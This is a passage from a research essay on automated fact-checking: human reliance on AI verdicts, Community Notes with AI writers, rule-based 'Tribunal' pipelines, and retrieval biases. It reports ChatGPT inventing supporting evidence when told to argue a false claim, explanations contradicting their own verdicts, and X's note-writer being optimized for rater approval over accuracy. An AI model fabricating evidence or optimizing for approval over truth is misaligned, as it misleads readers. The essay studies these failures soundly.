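The explanation and the paragraphs lead to equal accuracy when *p* is about 70%. ChatGPT was a little above that, which is why the two groups were almost equally accurate. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would judge 84% of claims correctly using the explanation and 78% using the paragraphs.

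By the same calculation for Kim and colleagues' experiment, showing people links with an explanation is better than showing links alone only if the model is right more than 57% of the time.

This weakens the case against model verdicts, because current models are probably well above both thresholds on questions like these. A reader who only wants to be right as often as possible may do better with a verdict. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that people would treat a better model as they treated ChatGPT in 2023. They might trust it more, which would help on most claims and hurt on the rest. Better models should also find better passages, which would raise the accuracy of people who saw only the evidence.

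Average accuracy also doesn't show how mistakes are distributed across claims. When the model gets a claim wrong, readers' accuracy is 35%, so about two thirds of them believe the wrong thing about it. With the paragraphs alone, just under half would. A newsroom might reasonably accept a slightly lower average to avoid misleading most of its readers about the same claim, especially an important one.

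### Fact-checks written by a model

An early test of a language model's verdicts gave a disappointing result, though such verdicts ought to help people if the model is accurate enough. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Half said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks by people, and some saw, or could choose to see, fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5.

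The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that someone believes minus the share of false ones. A person who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them, though this drop could have been due to chance.

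ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, calling 4 false and saying it was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as an error.

Some of its answers made readers' judgments worse. Belief in true headlines that it called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by about 9. The second result matters for abstention because some readers seem to have taken "I can't tell" as a reason to believe the headline. But only two false headlines got an unsure answer, so their topics may have strongly affected the figure.

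When people could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's fact-checks, about half looked at nearly all of them and the others looked at only a few. They looked about as often for true headlines as for false ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 45 people clicked on links every time they could, while 189 never did. Some people check habitually, and they don't seem especially good at picking the cases where checking would help.

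A study using a newer model found a different average result. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent …*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans discuss political headlines with chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. The researchers gave the chatbots left-wing or right-wing views and sources. Participants rated their trust in each headline before and after the conversation. Trust rose for true headlines and fell for false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's.

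The chatbot's mistakes and inconclusive answers also changed people's minds. Its first reply always opened with a verdict, and more than 95% of these replies had at least one citation, so showing sources didn't prevent the harm.

The improvement since 2023 fits with GPT-5.1 being a much better fact-checker than ChatGPT 3.5, but the experiments differed in other ways. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the same people rated the same headline before and after a conversation, and some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. They rated their trust on a five-point scale, while participants in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues answered yes or no. Neither experiment had a group that saw a model's evidence without its verdict.

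### Withholding the recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, uses the term "evaluative AI" for a system that deliberately leaves out the verdict. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to decide and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller thinks that most decision-support systems work like Bluster, and that people who hear a recommendation first tend to fixate on it.

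For the councillor's claim about library hours, such a system might list two possibilities, that the hours fell by a third or that they fell by less. The two timetables would be evidence against the first and for the second. A newspaper article repeating the councillor's figure would be weak evidence for the first. The reader would then choose between the two possibilities.

When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster. But that audience had come to hear about decision-making, and people using a real system may feel differently. Miller cites experiments in which methods that made people think for themselves worked better but were the least popular. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort. Miller recommends it for important, infrequent decisions made by someone who is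 accountable and has time, which fits a fact-checker better than someone scrolling through headlines.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who had to decide whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. The system measured how strongly each feature of the house supported each answer, using this formula:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature if the answer is right) / P(feature if the answer is wrong)]

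If old houses are three times as common among low-priced houses as among the rest, an old house's age has a weight of log 3 in favour of "low". A positive weight supports the answer and a negative one counts against it.

The system's prediction was right for half of the 12 houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against all three answers, but not the prediction.

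| What people saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a right prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Its evidence only | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three answers | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between people's confidence and the result, so lower is better. An answer given with 70% confidence scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

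Hiding the prediction reduced overreliance by about 20 points. Showing evidence on all three answers also produced the best Brier score and didn't take people any longer. Hiding the prediction alone was less successful because people struggled to interpret evidence when they couldn't see which answer it was for. If this carries over to fact-checking, a system that omits its label should still show which reading of the claim each passage supports.

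But withholding a verdict doesn't protect people from misleading evidence. When the system's prediction was wrong, people who hadn't seen it still agreed with it more than half the time. The prediction was based on the weights, so following the strongest evidence usually led to the same answer. For one house, the evidence favoured "medium" when the right answer was "high". In a follow-up with the same display, every participant who explained their decisions chose "medium".

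Estimating house prices is also very different from fact-checking. The features were six short facts that nobody disputed, and people could compare their weights at a glance. Passages from documents take longer to read, and a reader has to decide what each one means.

Si and colleagues' two opposing explanations are closer to fact-checking, and they show a danger in asking a language model for both sides. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for wins. He ranks fifth, but Si and colleagues had told ChatGPT to argue for the claim, so it invented evidence, repeating that he was third. People who saw both sides resisted ChatGPT's wrong verdicts about as well as people who saw the Wikipedia paragraphs, but they were less accurate when its verdict was right. A system that has to quote real passages for each side, and can report that it found none, should be less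 likely to create a false balance.

### Trust is not accuracy

Researchers often ask people whether they trust a fact-checking system, which is easier than testing whether it helps them. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment led by Penn State researchers. The 291 participants saw social media posts that an AI system or human fact-checkers had supposedly marked as false. Some posts came with a reference to contradicting information, some with a warning about suspicious wording and some with no explanation.

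People trusted AI and human fact-checkers equally overall. They thought AI was better at spotting suspicious language and humans were better at comparing evidence from several sources. They also preferred having an explanation. McVerry's account doesn't report whether any of the explanations helped people recognise false posts, so the experiment is evidence only of what people like.

Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. In *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (2025), Altoe, Pinto and Pinto asked 103 journalists to rate a system that turns a claim into ten questions, searches for answers, gives a verdict and writes an article. Almost all had fact-checking experience, and 93% rated the process as at least adequately trustworthy.

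They also compared the system's summaries with summaries by human fact-checkers. In 81% of the ratings, the system's summary was at least as credible and rigorous as the human one, but the two agreed on the facts in only 67%. So some journalists evidently found a summary credible even though its facts differed from a professional's. Altoe and colleagues didn't test whether the journalists could catch the system's mistakes or reach better verdicts with its help. Some journalists commented that they wanted clearer rules on how the system chose its sources and dealt with bias, which is a more useful finding than the high ratings.

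Kim and colleagues found that when Theta gave a wrong answer, adding an explanation and links made people more confident but barely changed their accuracy. Compared with seeing the answer alone, their accuracy went from 21.8% to 23.1%, while their confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.6 out of 7.

### Can a fluent justification persuade as strongly as a label?

In Kim and colleagues' study, each question had two possible answers, and Theta gave the right one half the time. People who ignored Theta would therefore have agreed with it 50% of the time on average. Participants agreed with it 72.7% of the time when it gave only an answer and 80.5% when it added an explanation. So the answer alone raised agreement by roughly 23 points, and the explanation raised it by about another 8.

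So in that study, most of the persuasion came from the label, and the justification added to it. Agreement with wrong answers also rose, from 78.2% to 82.8%. In Irons and colleagues' study, every group also saw an AI answer, and participants missed more errors when it came with a written explanation than when it came with paragraphs from the article. Warren and colleagues found no such effect, perhaps because their explanations pointed to particular phrases in texts that people could open on the same screen.

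None of these experiments tested a fluent justification with its verdict removed. It would probably persuade people nearly as well as one with a verdict if its conclusion was still obvious, as in "a drop of a quarter, not a third". Replacing labels with polished paragraphs may therefore leave most of the overreliance in place.

Readers don't always notice when a justification is bad. Three of Theta's explanations contradicted its own answer. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with these wrong answers less often than with wrong answers whose explanations were consistent, but they still agreed 69.7% of the time.

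Kim and colleagues suggest placing the sources above the explanation. For the library claim, a reader would then see the lines giving 48 and 36 hours before the sentence comparing them. This change would be easy to make, and researchers could test it against the usual order using the same claims and passages.

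## Who or what should give the verdict instead?

Most readers don't open the links, so somebody usually has to judge the evidence for them. That could be an editor at a fact-checking organisation, a crowd of volunteers, a fixed rule written into a program, or the language model after all. They compare roughly like this:

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost | What outsiders can inspect | Who answers for the verdict |
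|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Usually the standard for measuring the others | Hours or days per claim | The article and its sources | A named organisation |
| Crowd | High for the notes that appear, but most false posts may get none | Hundreds of volunteer ratings per displayed note | The notes, the ratings and the algorithm | Nobody in particular |
| Fixed rule | About the same as several readings by one model | Minutes of computing | Every recorded step, and the rule | Whoever publishes the rule |
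| Model | Good when it can find the evidence | Seconds or minutes of computing | Links and an explanation, which may not give the real reasons | Whoever publishes the verdict, if anyone does |

### An editor

The AI tools that fact-checkers have built for themselves mainly help them choose what to check. A newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network describes a dashboard that picks up claims from news, social media, podcasts, video and radio, and groups the ones likely to do harm. The dashboard links to the original clip or post, shows where else a claim has appeared, and alerts the team when somebody repeats a claim it has already debunked. The fact-checkers decide what to investigate and what to publish.

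PolitiFact has tested whether a chatbot could give verdicts. Abels (2023), in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, reported that ChatGPT gave the same rating as PolitiFact's reporters on half of 40 claims. Today's models are much better, but a panel of three journalists still decides PolitiFact's ratings.

Editors' accuracy is hard to measure because researchers usually treat their verdicts as the right answers. Comparing fact-checking organisations doesn't help much either, since they seldom check the same claims. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) cites a study in which Snopes and PolitiFact had only 6.5% of their claims in common between 2016 and 2022.

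An editor can defend a verdict and correct it, but there aren't enough editors, and they have less and less money. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, quotes Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, who told its annual conference that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models. An evidence record would save an editor much of the searching, but they would still have to read it.

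### A crowd

Community Notes, on the social network X, leaves the decision to volunteers. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate how helpful it is. X displays the note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

A majority vote wouldn't achieve this. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that X's algorithm works out a viewpoint for each rater from their past ratings, and that in practice this number closely follows their politics. In simplified form, the algorithm then fits this formula to the ratings:

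rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose 900 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 100 have a viewpoint of +1. Leaving out the baseline and the raters' generosity, two notes might come out like this:

| | Approval among the 900 | Approval among the 100 | Overall approval | Helpfulness | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
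| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 | 0 |

Note A would win a vote, but the formula attributes much of its support to slant, so Note B gets the higher helpfulness score. The real algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on the program at X, describe the entry test. At least 95% of an AI writer's last 50 notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. Another model predicts whether the notes address the claim without adding opinion. After that, the number of notes an AI writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

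hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

A writer with 24 helpful and 4 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 20%, so it can write up to 500 notes a day. At 10%, it could write only 50.

The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. But X itself runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, which produced 52% of the displayed notes in June by Miller and colleagues' count.

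X trained parts of the Community Writer on what raters had approved in the past. One model predicts which posts will get a displayed note and filters out many of the others. Another withdraws notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves the volunteers' time, and the program used only 22% of all ratings. But the program is therefore optimized for approval, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. If raters can never agree on a certain kind of claim, the program will probably learn to avoid such claims, however clear the evidence is.

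### How well the crowd judges

Raters seem to like notes written by AI. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of seven months of data by the think tank R Street, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Including ratings of notes that never appeared, there were 304 ratings for each AI note displayed and 908 for each human one.

AI writers could work only on posts that users had already questioned, though, so the two groups of notes weren't about the same posts. Li and Bakker avoided this problem by comparing 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. When a post had both kinds, the human note had usually come first and had more time to collect ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes got slightly higher helpfulness scores than the human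 notes, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

The AI notes' advantage also depended on the raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

Raters do stop some mistakes. The Columbia Journalism Review found an AI note calling Donald Trump a "private citizen" that raters had kept off the site. The notes that get through can also be very reliable. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

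But raters also stop accurate notes. In June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals 60 seconds before the others. Across the two updates, Pratt received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

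DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes correctly debunked the claim, many by citing the county's own results. X displayed none of the 60. Most had plenty of ratings, but the raters couldn't agree. DiResta concludes that on claims like this, people motivated to believe a falsehood can veto the correction.

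The problem was wider than this one case. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found no note on 93.1% of false posts about the November midterm elections, according to the Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Meta has replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar scheme, and the midterms were the scheme's first nationwide vote. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that the amateurs behaved differently from professionals.

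A missing note is also a poor way to abstain, because a reader on X who sees no note can't tell whether the raters disagreed, nobody wrote one, or the post was fine. An editor can publish an article explaining that the evidence is inconclusive.

### Building a note-writer

DiResta studied rumours over several election cycles before building an AI note-writer for the midterms. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a bot that watches for requests for notes about US elections, looks for evidence and drafts a correction. Several models sort the requests, write the drafts and check one another's work. DiResta approves every note before it goes to the raters, because the bot is still "sometimes a bit janky".

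The search was difficult because state and local government sites often block automated visitors, and election officials may explain an incident only on Facebook or X, where her bot may not be able to read it. The bot then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the official's explanation elsewhere. It has to cite that secondary source, though a careful person would cite the primary one.

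Rumours are also hard to check while they are new. Some turn out to be true, and somebody who knows about the incident has to find out what happened and explain it. On election day, the officials who could do this are busy running the election.

X has tried letting experienced contributors help an AI system revise its notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that only 1.8% of these collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. Far fewer people rated the collaborative notes, which may explain part of the gap. In the Los Angeles case, a collaborative note confirmed that the screenshot showing zero votes for Pratt was real, but did not mention that the claim based on it was false. The note was later corrected.

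Outsiders can inspect the crowd's process better than an editor's. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the algorithm, so DiResta could download the data and work out what had happened to the 60 notes. But the data didn't show why any particular rater had rejected the county's figures, and there was no one she could have asked to reconsider. The raters are volunteers, X leaves the decision to them, and the algorithm only combines their ratings.

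The crowd raters on X vote on a verdict that the model has already written, rather than judging raw evidence. R Street found that every AI note labelled its post as misleading, because X gives AI writers no other option.

### A fixed rule

A program can also derive the verdict from a rule that anyone can read. In the Tribunal that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, language models do the reading and code takes the final step:

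1. A model called the advocate proposes findings for or against the claim and quotes text for each. Another, the challenger, looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications without seeing the advocate's answer.
2. Code checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites.
3. A model called the auditor reads the quotations and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or do neither. It doesn't see who proposed them or what they were meant to show.
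4. Code accepts a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and no other rule blocks it.
5. Code derives the verdict. If the accepted findings all point the same way, the claim is supported or refuted. If they point both ways and nothing resolves the conflict, the evidence is conflicting. If there are no accepted findings, the Tribunal abstains.

In the library example, the advocate might quote the lines giving 48 and 36 hours as evidence against a fall of a third. If the auditor also read them as refuting the claim, the code would accept the finding and return "refuted".

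Pavlíček and colleagues gave 300 AVeriTeC claims to the Tribunal and to single models. Each claim came with a packet of passages, usually eight, which mixed the annotators' answers about that claim with answers about other claims, so the systems didn't have to search for evidence. They counted an abstention as "not enough information", which was the right answer for 45 of the claims.

The table shows the main results. A "9B" model has about nine billion parameters, and tokens are the chunks of text a model reads or writes.

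| Procedure | Correct out of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading by a 9B model | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| One reading by a 27B model | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| Majority of five readings by the 9B model | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal of 9B models | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| One 9B reading, replaced by the Tribunal's verdict if it reaches one | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

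Five other versions of the Tribunal, with larger or different models in some or all of the roles, got between 153 and 164 claims right. All six versions abstained on almost half of the claims. When they reached a verdict, it was correct 77% to 81% of the time.

The Tribunal was more useful as a second opinion. It corrected 16 of the 9B model's mistakes and replaced 7 of its correct verdicts with wrong ones. But asking the same model five times and taking the majority worked just as well with a similar amount of compute. Both gains were also small, given that just shuffling the passages changed whether the verdict was right on 8% of the claims.

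### What the rule can't fix

The Tribunal's advantage over a vote is its record of accepted quotations, which makes some faults easy to find. For example, one claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the packet had three figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. In one version of the Tribunal, the proposers and the auditor agreed that these figures refuted the claim. But the Tribunal abstained, because a rule in its code blocked any comparison over a period that the claim didn't mention, and the claim gave no dates. Anyone reading the record can see which rule caused the abstention and suggest a better one.

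Other faults are in the reading. The researchers repeated some of the tests without the annotators' answers, leaving only passages about other claims. The two single models and two versions of the Tribunal still reached verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims, when in most cases they should have abstained. (Many of these verdicts were right, perhaps because some passages happened to be relevant or the models remembered the answer.)

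One of these claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage about an unrelated news story mentioned a prank website called React 365. The system followed its rules at every step. Both proposers accurately quoted the passage as evidence against the vegan claim, the 9B auditor agreed, and the code returned "refuted".

Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes a note-writing bot with a step that could catch some of these errors. If the bot finds a fact-check on a related topic that doesn't directly rate the claim in the post, it writes nothing. It also cites only links from a real search, and rejects any note containing a web address the model wrote itself.

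The Tribunal's verdicts also depended heavily on the auditor. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same verdict on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models had proposed the findings. When the proposers were the same but the auditors differed in size, agreement fell to between 72% and 75%. So the Tribunal still relies on a good deal of judgement, most of it from one model.

One claim was about two named men who threw bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the eight-month sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B auditor accepted it as support for the claim, while the larger auditors didn't. A human editor would also have to judge whether the evidence was enough, and the final rule doesn't settle that.

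*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial system with a more elaborate rule. The system starts with even odds that a claim is supported and adjusts them after each answer from its models. It counts evidence from the same origin only once, so five copies of a report wouldn't raise the odds more than one copy would. It accepts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. In a test of whether documents supported sentences, the system scored 80.0% on a sample of 2,992 claims, while its strongest model alone scored 79.6%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

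Neither experiment shows that a rule makes verdicts more accurate than a cheaper use of the same models. The case for a rule therefore has to rest on the record it leaves of how a verdict was reached, and Pavlíček and colleagues didn't test whether that record helps a person check the verdict. In an earlier comparison, they read the findings behind three verdicts where the Tribunal had corrected a single model, and two of the three were based on bad reasoning.

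### The model after all

Many people already ask chatbots for a verdict instead of waiting for one from an editor, a crowd or a rule. Indicator reports an estimate that users of X made almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between March and September 2025. The chatbots answer within moments, even when asked about claims that no fact-checking organisation has time to check.

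Mike Caulfield, who has been building automated fact-checkers for eight years, thinks AI has already changed the profession. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he describes running his new fact-checking agent overnight on 82 photos from X. By morning it had written a sourced check of each one, and he thought the results were far beyond what almost any person could do.

One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found an interview from March 2011 in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found an announcement that the Xbox version would reach North American shops in June 2005. It concluded that the scene was fabricated.

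This is a good example of what a model can do with evidence. An experienced fact-checker could easily miss a detail like the release date, which a reader can check by opening the announcement.

But Caulfield was judging his own tool, and he didn't report an error rate. He also writes that the results require "human validation". If reading each check and opening its links took five minutes, all 82 would take almost seven hours. That is much faster than doing 82 fact-checks by hand, but an editor who is impressed by the first 20 may read the last 20 less carefully. Caulfield expects that by the middle of 2027, every fact-checker will be supervising batches like this.

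### Against seven professionals

Arya and colleagues provide a more formal test with RealTiCheck, a system that searches the web for news about a claim, has language models judge whether each source supports it, and combines the results. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims using the evidence available at the time. The claims were less than 24 hours old, so the models were unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

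RealTiCheck's F1 score for recognising supported claims was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement with the professionals. The score was higher, at 0.87, on claims where all the professionals agreed, which suggests that some of the system's "errors" were on claims where the professionals disagreed with each other.

These are strong results for such new claims, and they don't require very large models. *ClaimCheck* reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC using live web searches and a model with only four billion parameters. A small newsroom could afford to run a similar system on its own computers.

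The quality of the evidence made a large difference to RealTiCheck's score. On existing datasets, using only mainstream news sources improved the score by 5.9%, using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found an even larger effect. It tested how well 15 models could predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims, choosing from all six labels. Working from memory, the models had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. (Macro F1 averages the scores for the different labels, so a model can't do well just by recognising the common ones.) Longer reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models more than Google's.

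The researchers then gave the models summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles. The best system's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

This shows that the models could use good evidence when they had it. But the evidence was PolitiFact's own account of claims it had rated, so its journalists had already found and weighed the facts. The experiment is a good imitation of a chatbot answering a question about an old claim. We can learn much less from it about how a model would do with a claim that no one has checked, where somebody has to gather the evidence first.

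### Does greater accuracy answer the argument from transparency?

Greater accuracy is a partial answer, because someone who will never open a link is better off with a more accurate verdict, whether a person or a model gives it. If no editor is going to check the claim, a good model's verdict may be the only one available.

An accuracy figure describes a whole set of claims. A model that is right about 95% of 1,000 claims is wrong about 50, and nobody can tell from the figure which 50. If a politician thinks a "refuted" label is one of those errors, neither the politician nor the publisher can settle the matter by citing the average. They need the evidence on that claim and somebody who can change the verdict.

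Someone also has to choose how a system reaches its verdicts, however accurate it is. RealTiCheck has an adjustable threshold for how much of the evidence must support a claim. If three of the eight articles it finds support a claim, or 37.5%, the claim passes with a threshold of 25% and fails with one of 75%. Arya and colleagues recommend different settings for different purposes. The high threshold makes "supported" verdicts more dependable, with 88% of them matching the professionals', while the low one gives a better balance between the two kinds of mistake. A newsroom has to decide which kind it more wants to avoid, and its readers should be able to find out what it chose.

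People also have to measure the model's accuracy. Arya and colleagues could test RealTiCheck on new claims only because seven people had judged them independently. If editors always start from the model's verdict, their agreement with it will become weaker evidence that it is right. A newsroom could guard against this by having someone judge a random sample of claims from the evidence alone, then comparing the results with the model's verdicts.

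Models also depend on professional journalists and fact-checkers for much of their evidence. R Street found that AI notes often cited Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact, and DiResta's bot can make little progress on some rumours until a reporter has made a phone call. A cheap and accurate model could draw readers away from the organisations whose work makes it accurate.

How much a human should do therefore depends on the claim. Caulfield points out that most fact-checking repeats earlier work, such as recognising a photo that somebody debunked ten years ago. For those claims, a model can reasonably give the verdict and link to the original check, because an editor has already made the difficult choices and put their name to them. Nobody has yet checked a new claim about a disputed vote count, so an editor should look at the evidence before anyone publishes a verdict.

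## Can the choice of evidence decide the verdict in advance?

Suppose a system checks the councillor's claim that the library's hours have fallen by a third, and gives an editor three passages: the councillor's speech, a newspaper article repeating the figure and a letter from an angry reader. The system quotes all three accurately and doesn't label the claim true or false. The editor will probably still conclude that the claim is true, because the passages don't include the library's timetables.

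The objection to separating evidence from verdicts is that the choice of evidence always influences the verdict. No system can return everything, so it has to choose which passages the editor sees, in what order and with what words around them. If those choices settle the answer, the system has judged the claim and the editor only approves the result. Such choices are also harder to notice than a label, because a reader who sees "refuted" at least knows that the system has reached a conclusion.

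### Reading the claim and wording the search

A system that misreads a claim can check the evidence for the wrong thing. The system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested gave special treatment to claims about what somebody had said, which it recognised by words such as "declared". It therefore misread a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by 11 March 2020, and also misread "35% of revenue goes to states", because it took "states" for a verb. In both cases, it checked whether the evidence established who had said what and when, and withheld a correct verdict.

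The search terms matter too, and a claim makes a poor search query because it already contains an answer. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) reports that neutral queries returned somewhat more factual sources than left-leaning ones, but the results for right-leaning queries were less clear. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that, in tests on health questions, models agreed with the truth least often when the question presupposed something false, as happens when someone pastes a false claim into a chatbot.

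Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured the effect on the search itself. They built fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents each, so they knew which documents supported which answer. Ten models searched these worlds to answer questions, some of which came with a wrong suggestion, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure".

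When given the suggestion, GPT-5.6 Luna was 55.5 points less likely to find any document opposing it, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, and the simple keyword search returned documents containing that name. A search engine that matches meanings might have reduced the effect. Three Claude models showed no detectable effect, so the weakness is avoidable in language models.

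### What the search can reach

Websites can use a robots.txt file to tell automated visitors which pages not to visit. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

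Some of these crawlers only collect training data, and a system that uses an ordinary search engine may still find the articles. But between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites also barred ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. A system that obeys these restrictions may be able to quote an invented story but not the newspaper article that debunked it.

The language of the question also affects what a search returns. *Sources of Truth* (2026) describes an audit of AI search products' answers to questions about mental health. ChatGPT gave an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a Ghanaian language, and a third of its Twi answers had no sources. Perplexity gave roughly the same number in all seven languages tested.

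Even when a model has documents in two languages, it may not treat them equally. According to *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), models cite documents in the language of the question more accurately than documents in other languages. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) reports that the language of the question affects the answer much more when the documents contradict each other than when one of them lacks the information. So an editor who asks in English and one who asks in Hindi could get different accounts of the same dispute.

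### Ranking and cutting off

Xiao and Yu also tested whether the order of search results affected the models' answers. The first page had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. When they moved the wrong document above the right one, nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often, by between 7.6 and 66 points. (The tenth model had too many missing responses to tell.) When they instead gave the models all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

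Claude Opus 5's mistakes came from not reading far enough. When the wrong document was on top, it chose the wrong answer in 43% of the runs where it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 runs where it did. MiniMax M2.5 chose the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening the right document.

Ranking programs mostly measure how closely a passage resembles the query, and an outdated passage can resemble it just as closely as a current one. In *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), six such programs compared pairs of contradictory facts, one current and one outdated. They ranked the current fact higher in 46% to 56% of pairs, about as often as random ordering would.

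The cut-off then removes everything below a certain rank. Suppose a search finds 12 relevant passages, of which 8 support the claim and 4 oppose it, and the system passes on three at random. Of the 220 ways to choose three passages from the 12, 56 include only supporting passages, so there is about a 25% chance that the judge sees no opposing evidence.

| Passages passed on | Calculation | Chance that none opposes the claim |
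|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56/220 | 25% |
| 5 | 56/792 | 7% |
| 8 | 1/495 | 0.2% |

Real systems rank passages rather than choosing them at random. If the ranking made each supporting passage twice as likely to be picked as each opposing one at every draw, a selection of three would include no opposing passages 47% of the time (16/20 × 14/18 × 12/16). This bias is plausible, because an article that repeats the councillor's claim resembles the claim more closely than a timetable does.

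### Length and position

Passing on more passages makes it less likely that the judge sees only one side, but having more to read can be a problem even for a language model. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models claims with the evidence needed to judge them, and hid that evidence inside text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They tried 11 positions for the evidence, from beginning to end, and four text lengths, from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

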